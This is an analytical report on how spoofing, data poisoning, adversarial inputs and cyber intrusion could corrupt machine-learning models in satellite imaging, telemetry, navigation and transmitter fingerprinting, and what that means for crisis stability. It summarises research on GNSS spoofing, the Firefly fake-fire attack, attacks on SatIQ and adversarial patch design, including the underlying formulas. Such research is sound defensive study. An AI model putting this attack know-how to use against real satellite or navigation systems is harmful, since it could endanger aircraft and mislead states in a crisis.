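# Attacks on machine learning in satellite systems and their effect on crisis stability

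## Where satellite systems use machine learning

Machine learning produces a computer program, called a model, by fitting its behaviour to example data instead of having an engineer write out its rules. Satellite operators use models to sort images, look for faults in their spacecraft and predict close approaches between objects in orbit. Researchers are testing them on radio links, and several governments want to use them to track missiles. An adversary can make a model give wrong outputs in several ways. Because states depend on satellites to see what their rivals are doing, such attacks can affect crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis has a strong incentive to use force first.

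How much attacks on machine learning affect crisis stability depends a good deal on which models are in service. Much of the literature describes systems that exist only in simulation, so a reader can easily conclude that satellites already fly themselves.

### Segments and orbits

A satellite system has three segments. The space segment is the satellites. Each has a payload, which is the camera or radio equipment that carries out the mission, and a bus, which supplies power, points the spacecraft and handles commands. The ground segment is the antennas, control centres and data centres that run the satellites and process their data. The user segment is the terminals and receivers, from a military satellite telephone to the GPS chip in a car. Machine learning models can run in all three segments, so an attacker who cannot reach a satellite may still be able to reach a model in a data centre.

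Low Earth orbit (LEO) extends from a few hundred to about 2,000 km above the Earth. A satellite there circles the Earth in roughly one and a half to two hours and is in view of any one ground station for only minutes at a time. A satellite in geostationary orbit (GEO), about 36,000 km above the equator, stays over the same spot, so it is in view of the same stations all day but observes the ground from much farther away. Most imaging satellites fly in LEO. Many communications and missile-warning satellites fly in GEO, and GPS satellites fly between the two.

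Some satellites in low Earth orbit (LEO) are very small. Φsat-2, an experimental satellite of the European Space Agency (ESA), weighs 9 kg and measures 22 by 10 by 33 cm, according to ESA's *Facts and figures*. It orbits at 510 km. A two-way radio link carries commands up and telemetry (data on the spacecraft's condition) down, and a separate link sends the images. Any model on board has to share the satellite's limited power and computing capacity with its other systems.

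### How a model is trained, deployed and updated: Φ-Sat-1

During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs for a set of examples match the known answers as closely as possible. Weber and Franke point out in *Space-Domain AI Applications need Rigorous Security Risk Analysis* that the examples for space missions usually come from earlier in the same mission or from an older one. During inference, the trained model receives new data and produces an output. Some systems also keep learning from the data they receive in service.

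Φ-Sat-1, an ESA experiment launched on 3 September 2020, is the best-documented early case of inference on the satellite itself. Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth's surface at any moment, and the experiment aimed to discard cloudy images in orbit so that the narrow radio link carried only useful ones. Via Satellite (2020) reported that month on the first image processed in space by artificial intelligence. The claim to be first holds for neural networks, but NASA's EO-1 satellite had earlier run a cloud detector that compared six bands of light with fixed thresholds, according to *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (Du, Doan and colleagues, 2023).

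Du and colleagues write the Φ-Sat-1 detector as a function, y = f(x; θ), where x is the image, recorded at several wavelengths, and θ is the model's weights. The output y is 1 if the model finds significant cloud in the image and 0 if it does not. The satellite discards any image for which y is 1, so a clear image that the model wrongly marks as cloudy is lost, and nobody on the ground can look at it and notice the mistake.

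*CloudScout* (Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues, 2020) describes how the team built a model for detecting clouds in satellite images. ESA required an accuracy of at least 85%, a false-positive rate (clear images marked as cloudy) of no more than 1.2%, and a size of no more than 5 MB. Because no images from the new camera existed yet, the team took 21,546 image sets from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, converted them to resemble the camera's output and added random noise to copies of them. They first trained the network with every image that was at least 30% cloud labelled as cloudy, which taught it the shape of clouds. Then they froze the layers that had learned those shapes and retrained only the final layers, which make the decision, with the threshold at 70%. Finally, they converted the weights to shorter numbers that the satellite's chip could handle. That chip, the Myriad 2, draws a few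 watts, while the graphics processors on which engineers normally train models can draw 100 watts.

On test images the model reached 92% accuracy with 1% false positives. Those images were also imitations made from Sentinel-2 data, so the figures are weak evidence of accuracy in orbit. Du and colleagues show that a detector trained on Sentinel-2 images failed to find the clouds in comparable images from the American satellite Landsat 9. Sensors differ in how they respond to light and in how noisy they are. Even two copies of the same sensor can differ, and each drifts with age. Researchers call the resulting mismatch between training data and flight data a domain gap, and it can make a model fail without any attack.

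Operators therefore want to update a model after launch. The satellite sends images down, people label them, engineers retrain a copy of the model on the ground, and operators send the new weights up at the next suitable contact. The uplink limits the size of an update because engineers give it far less capacity than the downlink. ResNet50, a widely used image model with about 23 million weights, takes up 94 MB, nearly twenty times what Φ-Sat-1 allowed. Du and colleagues found that they could adapt it by changing and sending only 1% of its weights. They also warn that a model small enough to send whole may be less accurate and easier to mislead with crafted inputs. Each update adds new data to the training set and puts a new file on the satellite, and an attacker could exploit either.

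Machine learning models can be trained in orbit on a small scale. ESA Φ-lab's *World breakthrough in onboard AI model training presented by Φ-lab at IGARSS* describes how Oxford University and the research company Trillium Technologies trained a cloud detector aboard a D-Orbit spacecraft. A model prepared beforehand compressed each large image file into 128 numbers, and a second, tiny model learned from those numbers on board.

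### Image analysis since Φ-Sat-1

Image analysis is the most advanced use of machine learning in orbit. Φsat-2 launched in August 2024 with applications that detect clouds, turn images into street maps, find ships and compress pictures. Its operator, Open Cosmos, planned to upload two more applications after launch. The satellite began to deliver scientific data after ESA's engineers had spent nine months commissioning it, according to ESA's *Φsat-2 begins science phase for AI Earth images* (2025). ESA still calls it a demonstrator, meant to find the technology's limits and gaps.

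In 2026, the space company Loft Orbital and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran Gemma 3 on a satellite called YAM-9. Gemma 3 is a compact model from Google DeepMind that takes both an image and an instruction in ordinary language. Spider's Web's *Powiesz satelicie, czego szukać. On sam przeczesze Ziemię* (2026) reports that the researchers asked it to find places where nature meets built-up land, and infrastructure near railway junctions. The operators could change the task by sending up a new sentence, whereas an older detector looks for one kind of object and needs retraining before it can look for another. Nield's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* (2026) presents the test as a first, but a first demonstration is little evidence of how reliably such a model would work in regular service.

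Most satellite images still go to the ground for analysis, where computing power is plentiful and people can view the same images the model processes. For military intelligence, this analysis probably matters more today than any done in orbit.

### Telemetry and radio links

Satellites continually report their temperatures, voltages and currents. The traditional check compares each value with a fixed limit. A machine learning model can instead learn how the values normally change together, predict the next ones, and flag measurements that differ from the prediction. *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems*, a February 2026 survey by Shigol, Peled and colleagues at Ben-Gurion University, finds that such models currently advise human operators and do not diagnose faults on their own, and that published accounts often overestimate the models' performance. A model may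 miss a real fault, or it may report one that does not exist and prompt an unnecessary command.

Machine learning for anti-jamming is at an earlier stage. Jamming drowns a radio signal in noise, and a radio can escape by switching to another channel. Researchers train models to choose the channel by reinforcement learning, in which a simulated radio picks a channel, earns a reward when its message gets through, and gradually learns to favour the choices that worked. In one design for LEO networks that Shigol and colleagues examine, engineers would train the software for all the satellites together on the ground, and each satellite would then choose its own channel in orbit. Models that choose channels have run only in simulation, but models that recognise interference have been tested on the ground. One of these, tested at a network operations centre, learns to compress and rebuild normal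 signals and flags a signal it rebuilds badly as possible interference.

Machine learning for beam control has also been tested mostly in simulation. A communications satellite may have many narrow beams and too little power to use them all at once, so it hops between them on a schedule. In simulated tests, satellites carried more traffic when a model set the schedule according to demand. Shigol and colleagues know of no such model in orbit, but they name JoeySat, an ESA satellite with adjustable beams, as the kind of spacecraft that could carry one.

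### Collision avoidance and tracking other satellites

When two objects in orbit are about to pass close to each other, an operator has to estimate the chance of a collision and decide whether to move the satellite. Operators use machine-learning models to help with the estimate, mainly on the ground. Weber and Franke mention Neuraspace, a company that uses machine learning to provide commercial support for space-traffic management. If a manoeuvre seems necessary, the control centre sends the command to the satellite.

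Software that plans and flies the manoeuvre on board is newer. Shigol and colleagues class it as exploratory, and the most recent sign of progress is an August 2026 test. SatNews' *Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy* (2026) reports that Shield AI, an American defence company, and the software firm Sedaro validated what they call an AI pilot aboard a LEO satellite. The test moved this kind of autonomy from the laboratory into orbit, but it is weak evidence of how such software would behave near an unfamiliar spacecraft, let alone a hostile one.

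The same tracking data can show what other countries' satellites are doing. In *Visionary Versus Reactionary*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Bratu and Azcárate Ortega (2025) suggest that models could give early warning when a nearby satellite manoeuvres unexpectedly. They present this as an opportunity, and their worked examples are hypothetical. Militaries have obvious reasons to want such a tool, but the evidence that they already rely on one is much weaker than the evidence that they rely on machine learning for image analysis.

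### Missile warning and military use

Early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines. A background paper by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) states that early-warning systems use rule-based artificial intelligence to identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the information to human operators for validation. Developers write the rules in such software and can inspect each one. The software can still make errors or be deceived, but it is not vulnerable to attacks that exploit how a model learned from data. The claim that machine learning endangers missile warning today therefore requires evidence that some part of the warning process uses a learned model.

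The public record does not settle the point. SIPRI warns that secrecy severely limits what outsiders can learn about nuclear-related systems, and its claims differ a good deal in strength:

- **Announced plans and programmes.** India plans 50 surveillance satellites with artificial intelligence. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the government, plans five years of spending on labelled data to improve its models. The US Department of Defense is examining how models could help missile defences to follow cruise and hypersonic missiles, and to analyse data from sensors in LEO.
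- **Reports that rest on the press or on outside studies.** The US Missile Defense Agency has reportedly invested in models to improve threat detection. Russia is reportedly developing an artificial-intelligence control system for its S-500 air-defence missiles.
- **Inference by analysts.** Better image analysis might help a state to find and target another's missile silos, aircraft and mobile launchers.

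The plans for imagery are the only clear official commitment to machine learning on satellite data, and they concern surveillance, not attack warning. SIPRI's paper dates from September 2024, and work on missile tracking may well have advanced since then without being made public.

### What an attacker wants and knows

Security engineers sort attacks by whether they damage integrity, availability or confidentiality. An attack on integrity makes the model's outputs wrong, so that it misses a ship, for example, or reports a fault that is not there. An attack on availability overloads the model or slows it down, so that it does not work when somebody needs it. An attack on confidentiality exposes secrets, as when an attacker asks a model many questions and works out from the answers what data it was trained on or how to copy it. Attacks on integrity matter most for crises, and Shigol and colleagues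 also score them as the gravest risk overall.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. An attacker with full knowledge has its structure and weights, and can calculate which small change to an input will shift the output most. An attacker with partial knowledge may know only the type of model, or may only be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. They can still build a substitute model and use it to develop attacks that may also fool the original. Secrecy protects some satellites much better than others. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3, so an attacker could study the same base model that flew on YAM-9, but would have far less information about a classified military model.

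There are four main routes of attack on a model y = f(x; θ), which uses learned parameters θ to turn an input x into an output y. Spoofing presents a receiver or sensor with a false signal or scene, so the model works normally but on a false x. An adversarial input is an x deliberately altered to make the trained model give the wrong y. Data poisoning corrupts the examples used to learn θ and can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Cyber intrusion gives an attacker access to the computers and networks around the model, which may let them change x, θ or y directly.

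### Why a wrong output matters more in a crisis

An analyst who doubts a model's output can normally wait for the satellite's next pass or request an image from another sensor, but in a crisis there may be no time for either. Bratu and Azcárate Ortega note that a weapon aimed at a satellite in LEO may leave only minutes for a response, so waiting for instructions from the ground could mean losing the satellite. This is a good reason to let onboard software act alone, but doing so removes the person who might have caught a mistake.

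Both kinds of error become more serious. Leaders who dismiss a true warning may lose forces or satellites, and those who believe a false one may start the war they fear. They cannot check the warning for themselves, because satellites supply much of what they know about missile fields and armies across a border.

Bratu and Azcárate Ortega describe a hypothetical surveillance network that watches a disputed territory. Its model mistakes an odd reflection, caused by unusual weather, for a large troop incursion. Because its designers set it to respond within seconds, the system raises its alert status and prompts defensive preparations. The country across the border would then have to interpret real preparations prompted by a false detection.

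## Spoofing: false signals and false scenes

Spoofing uses a false signal or scene to mislead a model that may be working normally. If an army parks a convincing dummy tank in a field and an image model reports a tank, the report is wrong even though the model worked as trained.

An operator usually notices jamming because the receiver has no usable signal, but a spoofed receiver keeps producing plausible output. In a replay attack, a form of spoofing, the attacker records a genuine signal and retransmits it later or from somewhere else, so the content is authentic but its time or place of origin is false. Spoofing differs from an adversarial input, which exploits the way a particular trained model processes its data. A person may see nothing odd in an adversarial input, whereas a good spoof would mislead the person as well as the model.

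A spoofer needs to understand the sensor or the radio link, but not necessarily the model. This probably explains why Weber and Franke's risk tables list organised criminals, terrorists and business competitors among those who might spoof a spacecraft's telemetry, but list only professional hackers, state-sponsored groups and compromised insiders for adversarial attacks on satellite images.

### How a false signal shifts a GNSS position

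Global navigation satellite systems (GNSS), such as GPS, let a receiver work out its position from the time that radio signals take to arrive. Each satellite broadcasts where it is and when the signal left. The receiver multiplies the delay by the speed of light to get a distance. Its own clock is cheap and slightly wrong, so for each satellite i the measured distance is

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

where x is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the satellite's position, c is the speed of light and b is the error of the receiver's clock. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

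Light travels about 300,000 km in a second, so a timing error of 100 nanoseconds (a ten-millionth of a second) produces a range error of about 30 metres.

If a spoofer delays every signal by the same 100 nanoseconds, the delay looks like a clock error, so the receiver computes the wrong time but the correct position. To change the position, the spoofer has to delay the imitated signals by different amounts, chosen so that all the receiver's equations agree on the same false position. The receiver then can't detect the deception from the calculation alone. Simply rebroadcasting recorded signals gives the attacker less control, because every receiver that locks on to them computes the position of the antenna that recorded them.

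An attacker can overpower real GNSS signals with a low-power transmitter. The real signals come from more than 20,000 km away and arrive weaker than the receiver's own thermal noise, according to *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers* (2025). *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) reports that an attacker can spoof nearly any civilian GNSS device with free software and a cheap software-defined radio (one whose signals a computer generates).

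Most GNSS receivers compute position without a learned model, but spoofing them can still cause errors in models that use their output. For example, a model that looks for suspicious ship movements will find them if the ships' receivers report false positions.

### How common the interference is

Aircraft lost GPS roughly twice as often in 2025 as in 2021, though the rate barely rose in the last year. *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026), from the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, reports 28.1 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 30.9 in 2022, 39.9 in 2023, 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These figures probably capture jamming better than spoofing, since a spoofed receiver may not lose its signal.

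In a separate IATA incident database, spoofing incidents rose by 193% and jamming incidents by 67% between 2023 and 2025, according to Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation*. Some of the rise in spoofing may reflect crews who have learned to recognise and report it.

Interference is concentrated near wars. Sweden and five neighbouring countries told the International Civil Aviation Organization that Russian jamming and spoofing had disrupted nearly 123,000 flights in the first four months of 2025. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* also reports that more than 27% of the region's flights experienced interference in April. Benoit Figuet of the Zurich University of Applied Sciences estimates that interference affects about 900 flights a day (Hunt, 2026, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*).

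Spoofing can make an aircraft's ground-proximity system sound a "pull up" alarm at a safe height. Some pilots switch the alarm off. The president of the international pilots' federation told Hunt that he feared pilots would stop trusting the system.

IATA (2026) reported 1.32 accidents per million flights in 2025, down from 1.42 in 2024 but slightly above the five-year average of 1.27. These rates cover accidents from every cause, so they do not measure how much danger spoofing creates.

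Most victims are receivers on Earth or in aircraft, and most are probably not the intended targets. *GPU-accelerated Direct Geolocation of GNSS Interference* (2025) describes civilian ships and aircraft as likely bystanders to electronic warfare. Satellites in LEO are usually far enough from the transmitters to keep tracking the authentic signals, so researchers can use them to locate the interference. However, in *How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat* (Waterman, 2023), Capella Space, which runs radar-imaging satellites, said it had seen interference with both GPS and its imaging data, though this does not establish that anyone spoofed the satellites.

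### False fires in satellite data

In the Firefly attack, the false data enter after the satellite's sensor has taken its measurements, and the fire detector is not a learned model. Weber and Franke's description of Firefly as an early attack on artificial intelligence in space, carried out by spoofing a sensor, is therefore misleading.

Salkield and colleagues studied NASA's Terra and Aqua satellites, which send down visible and infrared images without encryption so that scientists anywhere can receive them. A NASA service called FIRMS turns the images into a map of active fires for users in more than 160 countries. In their attack, someone near a ground station transmits a stronger signal over the satellite's own, and the station receives the false signal instead.

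The assumed equipment was a software-defined radio, a converter to reach the satellites' higher frequencies, an amplifier and a dish. Salkield and colleagues estimated that the radio equipment would cost less than $1,000. They did not build the transmitter or send anything over the air. Their experiment began at the point where a receiver has already turned the radio signal into data:

1. They downloaded archived data showing California during the fires of 2015.
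2. They changed the readings in two infrared channels at chosen places. NASA's software locates each reading by matching the visible image to a terrain map, so starting from real images kept the locations consistent.
3. They repackaged the data in the satellites' transmission format, using software that they had to write themselves.
4. They ran the result through a laboratory copy of NASA's processing software.

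The software marked fires that did not exist. When the team flattened the infrared readings instead, the software stopped marking real fires. Hiding a fire was easier than faking one, because a fake fire has to pass checks against its surroundings. Salkield and colleagues think an attacker could hide fires in real time.

The detector, MOD14, applies fixed rules, which *Early Stage Forest Fire Detection from Himawari-8 AHI Images* describes. A pixel becomes a candidate if its temperature in the 4-micrometre band is more than 5 kelvin above the regional average and the gap between its 4- and 11-micrometre temperatures is also more than 5 kelvin above average. The software then compares the candidate with its neighbours. Firefly is therefore good evidence that unauthenticated data can corrupt an automated product, but it does not test machine learning. A learned detector would have received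 the same false temperatures and might have been easier or harder to fool.

It is less certain that the radio part would be this cheap. Salkield, Birnbach and colleagues (2023) warn against assuming that other satellite links are as cheap to spoof as GNSS. Solenthaler, Smailes and Strohmeier (2025), in *OrbID*, put the budget for overpowering a satellite signal at about $2,000, which is still within reach of a small group. The attacker must also transmit near the station or use a suitably directional antenna. A second station elsewhere would receive the genuine data, so comparing data from the two stations would expose the spoofing. Many volunteer stations receive data from Terra and Aqua, which makes this comparison easy, but other satellites may not have as many.

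### False scenes and false tracks

An attacker can also change the scene a satellite photographs without touching the radio link. Armies used camouflage and dummy equipment against aerial cameras long before satellites existed. A decoy with the right shape and size will probably fool a model trained on ordinary photographs, especially if it can also fool an analyst. It is less likely to work if the operator also has radar or infrared images, since the decoy must then reflect radio waves or give off heat like the real object. Outsiders can only guess how often decoys have fooled military image models, and the armies that know have good reason not to publish it.

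Dazzling, in which a laser overloads a satellite's camera, is closer to jamming than to spoofing. It washes out part of the image, usually visibly. A subtler attack would feed a sensor light or other energy that it registers as a normal reading. *Position Paper* (2023), presented at a security symposium, argues that satellite designers should plan for such attacks, because cheap commercial sensors are spreading to small satellites and researchers have spoofed sensors on Earth. It warns that false readings could provoke a manoeuvre that ends the mission. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on an analogy with attacks on Earth and does not show that anyone has spoofed a satellite's sensors in orbit.

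False readings can also come from inside the spacecraft. *Silent Subversion* (Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar, 2026) demonstrates this, though only in NASA's NOS3 satellite simulator, where a compromised supplier's component sent false telemetry. A model that monitors telemetry for faults would miss the attack if the false values looked ordinary.

There is even less evidence on false objects in space-tracking data. Aircraft broadcast their positions over an unauthenticated radio channel, and Salkield and colleagues note that attackers can use it to create ghost aircraft or mask real ones. Spoofed GPS also makes real aircraft report false positions, which *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026) tries to detect by looking for abrupt jumps in their reported tracks. Satellites are different because radars and telescopes can observe them without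 relying on their own reports. A false track that made one satellite appear to approach another would matter a great deal in a crisis, but producing it would probably require deceiving several sensors or breaking into the database that combines their data.

### Recognising a satellite by its transmitter

Many older satellites cannot authenticate the messages they send and are hard to upgrade in orbit, so researchers have trained models to recognise the transmitter itself. Because of small variations in manufacture, each radio distorts its signals slightly differently. A model on the ground can learn these distortions, known as a radio fingerprint, without any change to the satellite.

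The model converts a short recording into a list of numbers. Training pulls recordings from the same transmitter together and pushes recordings from different transmitters apart. Solenthaler and colleagues do this by minimising

L = max(m + d(p, p₊) − d(p, p₋), 0)

where p is the fingerprint of one recording, p₊ comes from the same transmitter, p₋ comes from a different one, d is the distance between two fingerprints and m is the margin the designers want between them. In service, the system compares each new message with a stored example and accepts it if the distance is below a threshold.

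Solenthaler and colleagues tested this on Orbcomm, a network of communications satellites established between 1995 and 2000. They collected 8,992,474 packets at two sites in Switzerland. During training, they cut each signal into pieces and shuffled them so that the model could not simply read the satellite's identity number.

They measured success by the area under a curve (AUC) that plots correct acceptances against false ones, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The model scored 0.53 at telling one Orbcomm satellite from another, barely better than guessing. Comparing each message with three stored examples raised the score to 0.62. The score was 0.98 for telling real satellite signals from copies replayed by a software-defined radio.

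So the model could usually detect when a message had not come from a satellite, even though it could not identify which satellite had sent a genuine one. That may be enough to catch a spoofer. The 0.98 result needs some caution because the replayed signals came from one radio and travelled over a cable. The model may have partly learned to recognise that set-up, and a different radio transmitting through the air could be harder to catch.

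### Attacks on transmitter recognition

In *Watch This Space*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2023) built SatIQ, a fingerprinting system for Iridium, a satellite telephone and data network. In *SATversary*, Smailes, Köhler and colleagues (2025) attacked SatIQ with signals sent over a cable rather than over the air. In most tests, the signals passed through a device that imitates the distortions of a radio channel.

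The first attack, strictly a crafted perturbation rather than a spoof, made SatIQ reject genuine messages. It used the model's weights to calculate a weak signal that shifted a message's fingerprint as far as possible from the stored example. SatIQ normally accepted 95% of genuine messages, but it rejected half of them when the added signal had between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the satellite's power. Ordinary noise needed about half the satellite's power to have the same effect.

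The second attack corrupted the stored examples. The system updates an example when a new message is close enough to be accepted but different enough to suggest that the fingerprint has drifted. Smailes and colleagues calculated a series of messages, each just inside the limit, that moved the example step by step until the system accepted another transmitter. The change was harder to notice if the system also kept accepting the original satellite, but the attack could not achieve this when the acceptance threshold was strict. The attacker also needs a way to insert the messages, and the team did not show that an inexpensive radio could reproduce them accurately enough.

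The third attack used two models trained against each other. A generator altered replayed messages to cancel the marks left by the attacker's radio, and a discriminator classified messages as altered or genuine. The table gives SatIQ's equal error rate, which is its error rate at the threshold where it accepts fakes as often as it rejects genuine messages. A rate of 50% is no better than guessing.

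| Test conditions | Plain replay | Replay altered by the generator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cable only | 39.1% | 41.9% |
| Clear radio channel | 26.4% | 39.8% |
| Heavily obstructed channel | 26.4% | 26.5% |

The generator helped the attack a good deal in the clear channel but hardly at all in the obstructed one. An attacker with a transmitter in plain view of the antenna, perhaps on a drone, would have conditions closer to the clear channel. SatIQ had considerable difficulty detecting even plain replays, so SatIQ would be a weak defence on its own.

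The discriminator was useful as a defence. Its equal error rate was about 0.4% against replays from the attacker's radios, including units of the same type that were not used in training. It needs genuine messages from only one transmitter, so the operator of a single satellite could use it. But on a separate set of replays made with unfamiliar equipment, its error rate was 15.9%, against 7.7% for the original SatIQ, even when each system compared a message with 16 examples. Smailes and colleagues recommend training it on more kinds of radio before anyone deploys it.

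Even if the system wrongly rejected only 0.4% of messages, it would raise many false alarms on a busy network. The Iridium data set contains 1.7 million messages collected over 40 days, or about 42,500 a day, which would mean about 170 false alarms daily. An operator could loosen the threshold, but this would let more fakes through. Smailes and colleagues suggest that operators could instead use fingerprints for monitoring and for investigating an attack afterwards, which seems safer at present.

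### What authentication can and cannot stop

Cryptographic authentication gives much stronger protection against invented messages. The sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message, and the receiver checks that the code matches. An attacker who lacks the key cannot produce a valid code for a false message, even if his radio closely imitates the satellite's. If Terra and Aqua had authenticated their data, the false fire data in Firefly would have failed the check.

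Cryptographic protection works only if the key stays secret and the method is sound. Salkield and colleagues report that the South Korean satellite COMS-1 used outdated encryption from which people extracted customers' keys, and that the keys for a later satellite, GEO-KOMPSAT-2A, leaked on the national weather service's website. The American weather satellite JPSS-2 sends its data down without authentication even though it was launched in 2022, and satellites often stay in service for decades.

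Authentication does not prevent jamming and only partly prevents replay. A receiver can reject an old message if the authenticated part includes a time or a serial number. GNSS is harder to protect because the computed position depends on the signal's arrival time as well as its content. An attacker who rebroadcasts an encrypted navigation signal after a short delay can shift that position without knowing the key.

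Authentication also does not help when the data are false before the satellite signs them. A compromised component can supply false telemetry that the spacecraft transmits with a valid authentication code, and authenticating a photograph of a dummy tank does not reveal that the tank is fake. To detect either deception, the operator needs an independent measurement, such as one from a second sensor or from another satellite observing the same place.

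## Adversarial inputs to satellite vision

Even when a satellite photographs a real scene and delivers the authenticated image intact, an image model can misread it if somebody designed the scene to mislead that model. Such an adversarial input exploits the model's learned weights, so it need not resemble the object the model reports, and a person might see only an oddly coloured poster.

An attacker can alter either the image file or the scene it shows. Altering the file works very well in the laboratory but requires access to the data. Placing a pattern on the ground does not require that access, but the evidence that it would work against a satellite is weak.

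### How a small change flips an answer

The standard formulation starts from the loss L, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the correct answer t. Training adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps θ fixed and looks for the change d to an image x that will

maximise L(f(x + d; θ), t), with |dᵢ| ≤ e for every pixel i

The limit e keeps the change too small for a person to notice. The fast gradient sign method finds an approximate solution in one step:

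d = e · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The method changes every pixel by the full amount e in whichever direction raises the loss. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, credit Ian Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) with one of the founding formulations of such attacks. Stronger methods take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

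A toy detector that looks for an aircraft in an image of 10,000 pixels shows why this works. Each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The detector multiplies each brightness by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and a constant, and reports an aircraft if the total is above 0. A photograph of an empty runway scores −0.5, so the detector correctly reports no aircraft.

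The attacker adds 0.02 to the brightness of every pixel with a positive weight and subtracts 0.02 from every pixel with a negative weight. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, but 10,000 of them raise it by 2.0, to 1.5, and the detector reports an aircraft. The attacker has changed each pixel by about five levels on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. An average change of about 1.3 levels would have been enough.

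Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.02, a hundredth as much as the adversarial change, because about half the individual changes would push the score up and half would push it down. So a model can cope well with a noisy camera and still fail against an adversarial change that looks like noise to a person. Real image models aren't linear, but they often behave roughly as if they were over small changes, so tiny effects can add up in the same way.

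### From the image file to the ground

To change all 10,000 pixels, the attacker has to reach the data somewhere between the camera and the model. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang et al., 2022) points out that an attacker who has broken into the network could probably do far more damage by other means. *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft* (Thummala, Sharma et al., 2024) similarly says that an attacker who can already command the spacecraft is unlikely to bother with subtle changes to its inputs.

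I think this objection is mostly right, but it leaves out secrecy. An operator will notice missing images, but may not notice a wrong answer about an image that looks normal. Hartnett and colleagues also concede one realistic case, in which an attacker alters images as they pass from the organisation that collects them to the one that analyses them. An unauthenticated downlink, like those of Terra and Aqua, might give an attacker a similar opportunity.

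An attacker without any access can only change the part of the scene that he can cover, but he can change that part a lot, even from black to white. Suppose he lays a 3 m × 3 m panel on the toy detector's runway. The panel fills 10 × 10 = 100 pixels if each pixel covers 0.3 m of ground on each side, but only one pixel if each covers 3 m.

| Attack on the toy detector | Pixels changed | Largest change per pixel | Largest shift | New score |
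|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Altered image file | 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 m panel at 0.3 m per pixel | 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 m panel at 3 m per pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | −0.49 |

The panel changes the model's output in the sharper image but not in the coarser one, because it must fill more than 50 pixels to work. A 3 m square panel therefore works only if the camera's resolution is about 0.42 m per pixel or finer. At 3 m per pixel, the attacker would need a panel about 21 m square.

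Even in the sharper image, the pattern can shift the score by at most 1.0, and only if every square lands exactly on one pixel and covers ground of the opposite brightness. If a pixel straddles a light square and a dark one, the camera averages them, and their effects on the score may cancel. Haze and shadow reduce the contrast, and a slanted view squeezes the pattern.

Designers try to allow for this by optimising the pattern over many simulated photographs, with random changes of size, rotation, brightness and contrast. They call the technique expectation over transformation. For a printed patch P that hides cars, Woo and Lee minimise

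L(P) = S(P) + 0.01 · N(P) + 2.5 · V(P)

where S is the detector's highest confidence that the image contains an object, N is a penalty for colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and V is a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The last term matters a good deal. In their digital tests of strips laid around a car, the patch cut the detector's confidence by 33% without the smoothness penalty and by 79% with it. When they made the penalty sixteen times larger, the patch became almost a plain colour and the cut shrank to 47%.

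### Early tests with printed patches

The first outdoor tests gave contradictory results. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a car detector they had full access to. They photographed a street from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 m up, and a car park from a drone at 60 m. They used the photographs to design adversarial patches, which they printed and put on or around three cars. They then filmed the same places.

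In the street, patches on the car's roof (about 1.2 m by 0.8 m) cut the detector's average confidence by 66% to 80%. In the car park, they cut it by amounts ranging from 25% for a white car in the sun to 79% for a blue car in the shade. Strips on the ground around the car had worked better than roof patches in digital tests but worked less well outdoors, probably because their effect depended on their exact position relative to the car.

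These effects are large, but the attackers had the advantage of knowing the detector's weights and rehearsing at the scene. They also didn't print any random patterns for comparison. In the digital tests, random patterns had cut confidence by 22% to 51%, so part of the outdoor effect may have come just from covering the roof.

Hartnett and colleagues, most of them at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, attacked four versions of a widely used detector, three of which they had trained further on satellite, aircraft or drone images. Their digital attack worked, but their physical attack failed completely. For the version trained on aerial photographs of cars, the larger digital patch cut average precision (a combined measure of missed and false detections) from 0.45 to zero, while a random pattern of the same size cut it only to 0.27.

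The team then printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 m) square, attached them to a Jeep or laid them along its route, and used a drone to film it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 m), as it drove around a desert property. They found no frame in which a patch worked. Close-up photographs taken with a mobile phone did produce false detections, which suggests that the printing was not the main problem.

The printed patch probably performed poorly because of its scale. One patch covered the equivalent of 48 m of ground in the satellite images used to design it, but the team printed it 1.2 m wide. In a purely digital test, resizing a patch to 89.5% of its original size removed its effect completely. The designers had trained most of their patches at a single size, so the experiment is a better guide to what happens when an attacker cannot test a patch under the conditions of the real photograph than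 to what a careful attacker could achieve.

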